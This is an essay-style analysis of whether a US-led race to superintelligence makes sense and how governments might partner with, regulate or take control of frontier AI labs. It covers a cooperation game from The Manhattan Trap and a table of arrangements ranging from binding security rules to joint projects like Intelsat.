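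In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman (2024) argue that a US-led race to superintelligence would defeat its own purpose. They accept two assumptions made by the race's supporters: that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that rival states understand this and want above all to survive. If so, a rival that can steal the project's work will keep up with it, while one that can't may attack the data centres before the project succeeds. Better security would therefore reduce the risk of theft but increase the risk of war. Centralising the project would also make it easier to destroy.

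*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which draws on their paper, adds that a race could make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

The danger of attack comes from the decisive advantage, so a well-protected private lab about to gain one would face it too. But a state project would make the military purpose plainer and could give the attacker a single target. Katzke and Futerman allow that AI may instead spread gradually, with no country gaining a decisive advantage. In that case, both the motive for attack and the case for a race would be much weaker.

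They prefer an agreement in which both countries hold back, and they use a simple game to show why it might work. Each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let *q* be the chance that the other country holds back. Holding back is better if 10*q* > 2*q* + (1 − *q*), which is true whenever *q* is above 1/9, so with these payoffs a country needs very little trust to cooperate.

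The result depends on how much a country would gain by racing alone. Katzke and Futerman set that gain at only 2 because the winner might lose control of its AI or its democracy. If it were 9, holding back would make sense for a country only if there were at least an even chance that the other would hold back too. At 10 or more, a country could never do better by holding back. Someone who thinks an American victory would protect democracy might well choose such a number, so the game is more useful for explaining the disagreement than for resolving it.

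### Could early partnership prevent a takeover?

Some industry leaders think that cooperation is the best protection against nationalization. Alex Karp, head of the military software supplier Palantir, warned in March 2026 that the government would nationalize the technology if Silicon Valley both took white-collar jobs and snubbed the military, according to Futurism. The same month, Sam Altman defended OpenAI's hurried deal with the Pentagon as an attempt to calm the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. That dispute had raised the prospect of the government nationalizing a lab, according to *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal* (Kahn, 2026). Altman also said it might have been better if AGI "were a government project", though he thought that unlikely on the current path.

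Both men had a stake in this view, since Palantir sells to the military and Altman had just signed the deal. Events since then give this view little support. The government blacklisted Anthropic after it refused the Pentagon's terms but did not try to take the company over. OpenAI cooperated, and a few months later Altman was offering the government shares.

There is still a sensible case for early partnership. A publicly known theft of weights is probably the event most likely to make a government takeover popular, and partnership should make such a theft less likely. It also gives worried officials an option short of seizing the company. But officials who have vetted a lab's staff and studied its systems would find the lab easier to take over. If someone stole the weights despite the government's help, supporters of a state project could say that partnership had failed. Whether partnership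 makes a takeover more or less likely overall probably depends on how much the help improves security.

Aschenbrenner, by contrast, thinks that if a government project is coming anyway, it should start early enough to fix the labs' security before the most dangerous models exist. Hadshar and Davidson accept that reasoning but deny that the project is inevitable. Rising training costs may leave fewer labs, but if a model earns more than twice what it costs to train, the market can support a second developer. Governments can also get involved through contracts and partnerships without merging the labs.

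### What lies between partnership and state control?

| Arrangement | Existing example | What it adds to security | Sign that labs are moving towards it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding security rules | Nuclear power plants | Covers labs that would decline voluntary help | Voluntary tests become a condition of training or releasing a model |
| Government shareholding | Intel | Almost nothing by itself | The shares come with votes, board seats or a veto |
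| Defence-contractor rules | Lockheed Martin | Clearances and inspections that cover the model itself | Officials classify a model that the lab had meant to sell |
| Government site, private operator | Los Alamos | Official guards, and state control over equipment and entry | The lab's best model may run only on the government's site |
| Joint project | Intelsat | Pooled experts and fewer copies to guard, but a richer target | Officials ask labs to share chips, staff or weights |

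Binding rules probably add the most security for the least loss of independence. Arnold's plan would combine them with much of what defence contractors accept. The shareholding shows that the state can gain a lot of influence over a company without making its weights safer, unless the state uses a veto to keep out foreign investors.

A government site would help most with guards, hardware and physical access. It would do less about insiders, and it would make it harder for the lab to serve customers. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), written at Los Alamos National Laboratory, argues that the government lacks the computing infrastructure and flexible procurement to make full use of the best models. It calls for closer partnerships with the companies that build them, not a takeover. The paper is mainly about using the models for defence rather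 than protecting the weights, but the gaps it describes suggest that a state project would depend heavily on the labs' staff and computers.

Intelsat, founded in 1964, was an international organization in which governments and telecommunications companies shared ownership of a commercial satellite network. In a Forethought interview, Hadshar discusses it as a model for AGI that treats the technology as commercial infrastructure instead of a weapon. Such an arrangement could give several countries a say and so spread power more widely than a purely American project would. But each member with access to the weights would give attackers another target from which to steal them.

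A government need not go through these arrangements in order. It could use the Defense Production Act on a lab that had never accepted help, or stay for decades at the stage of binding rules, as it has with nuclear power. The June 2026 order against two Anthropic models was already a temporary form of control over release. A permanent power to approve every release would be a bigger step than many security measures that sound more drastic, such as armed guards.

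The clearest sign of state control would be a change in who makes the lab's main decisions. A lab with government guards and security-cleared staff is still private if its own managers can end the partnership and decide what to train, whom to hire and which customers to serve. If officials make those decisions, the state runs the lab, even if its shares still trade on the stock market.
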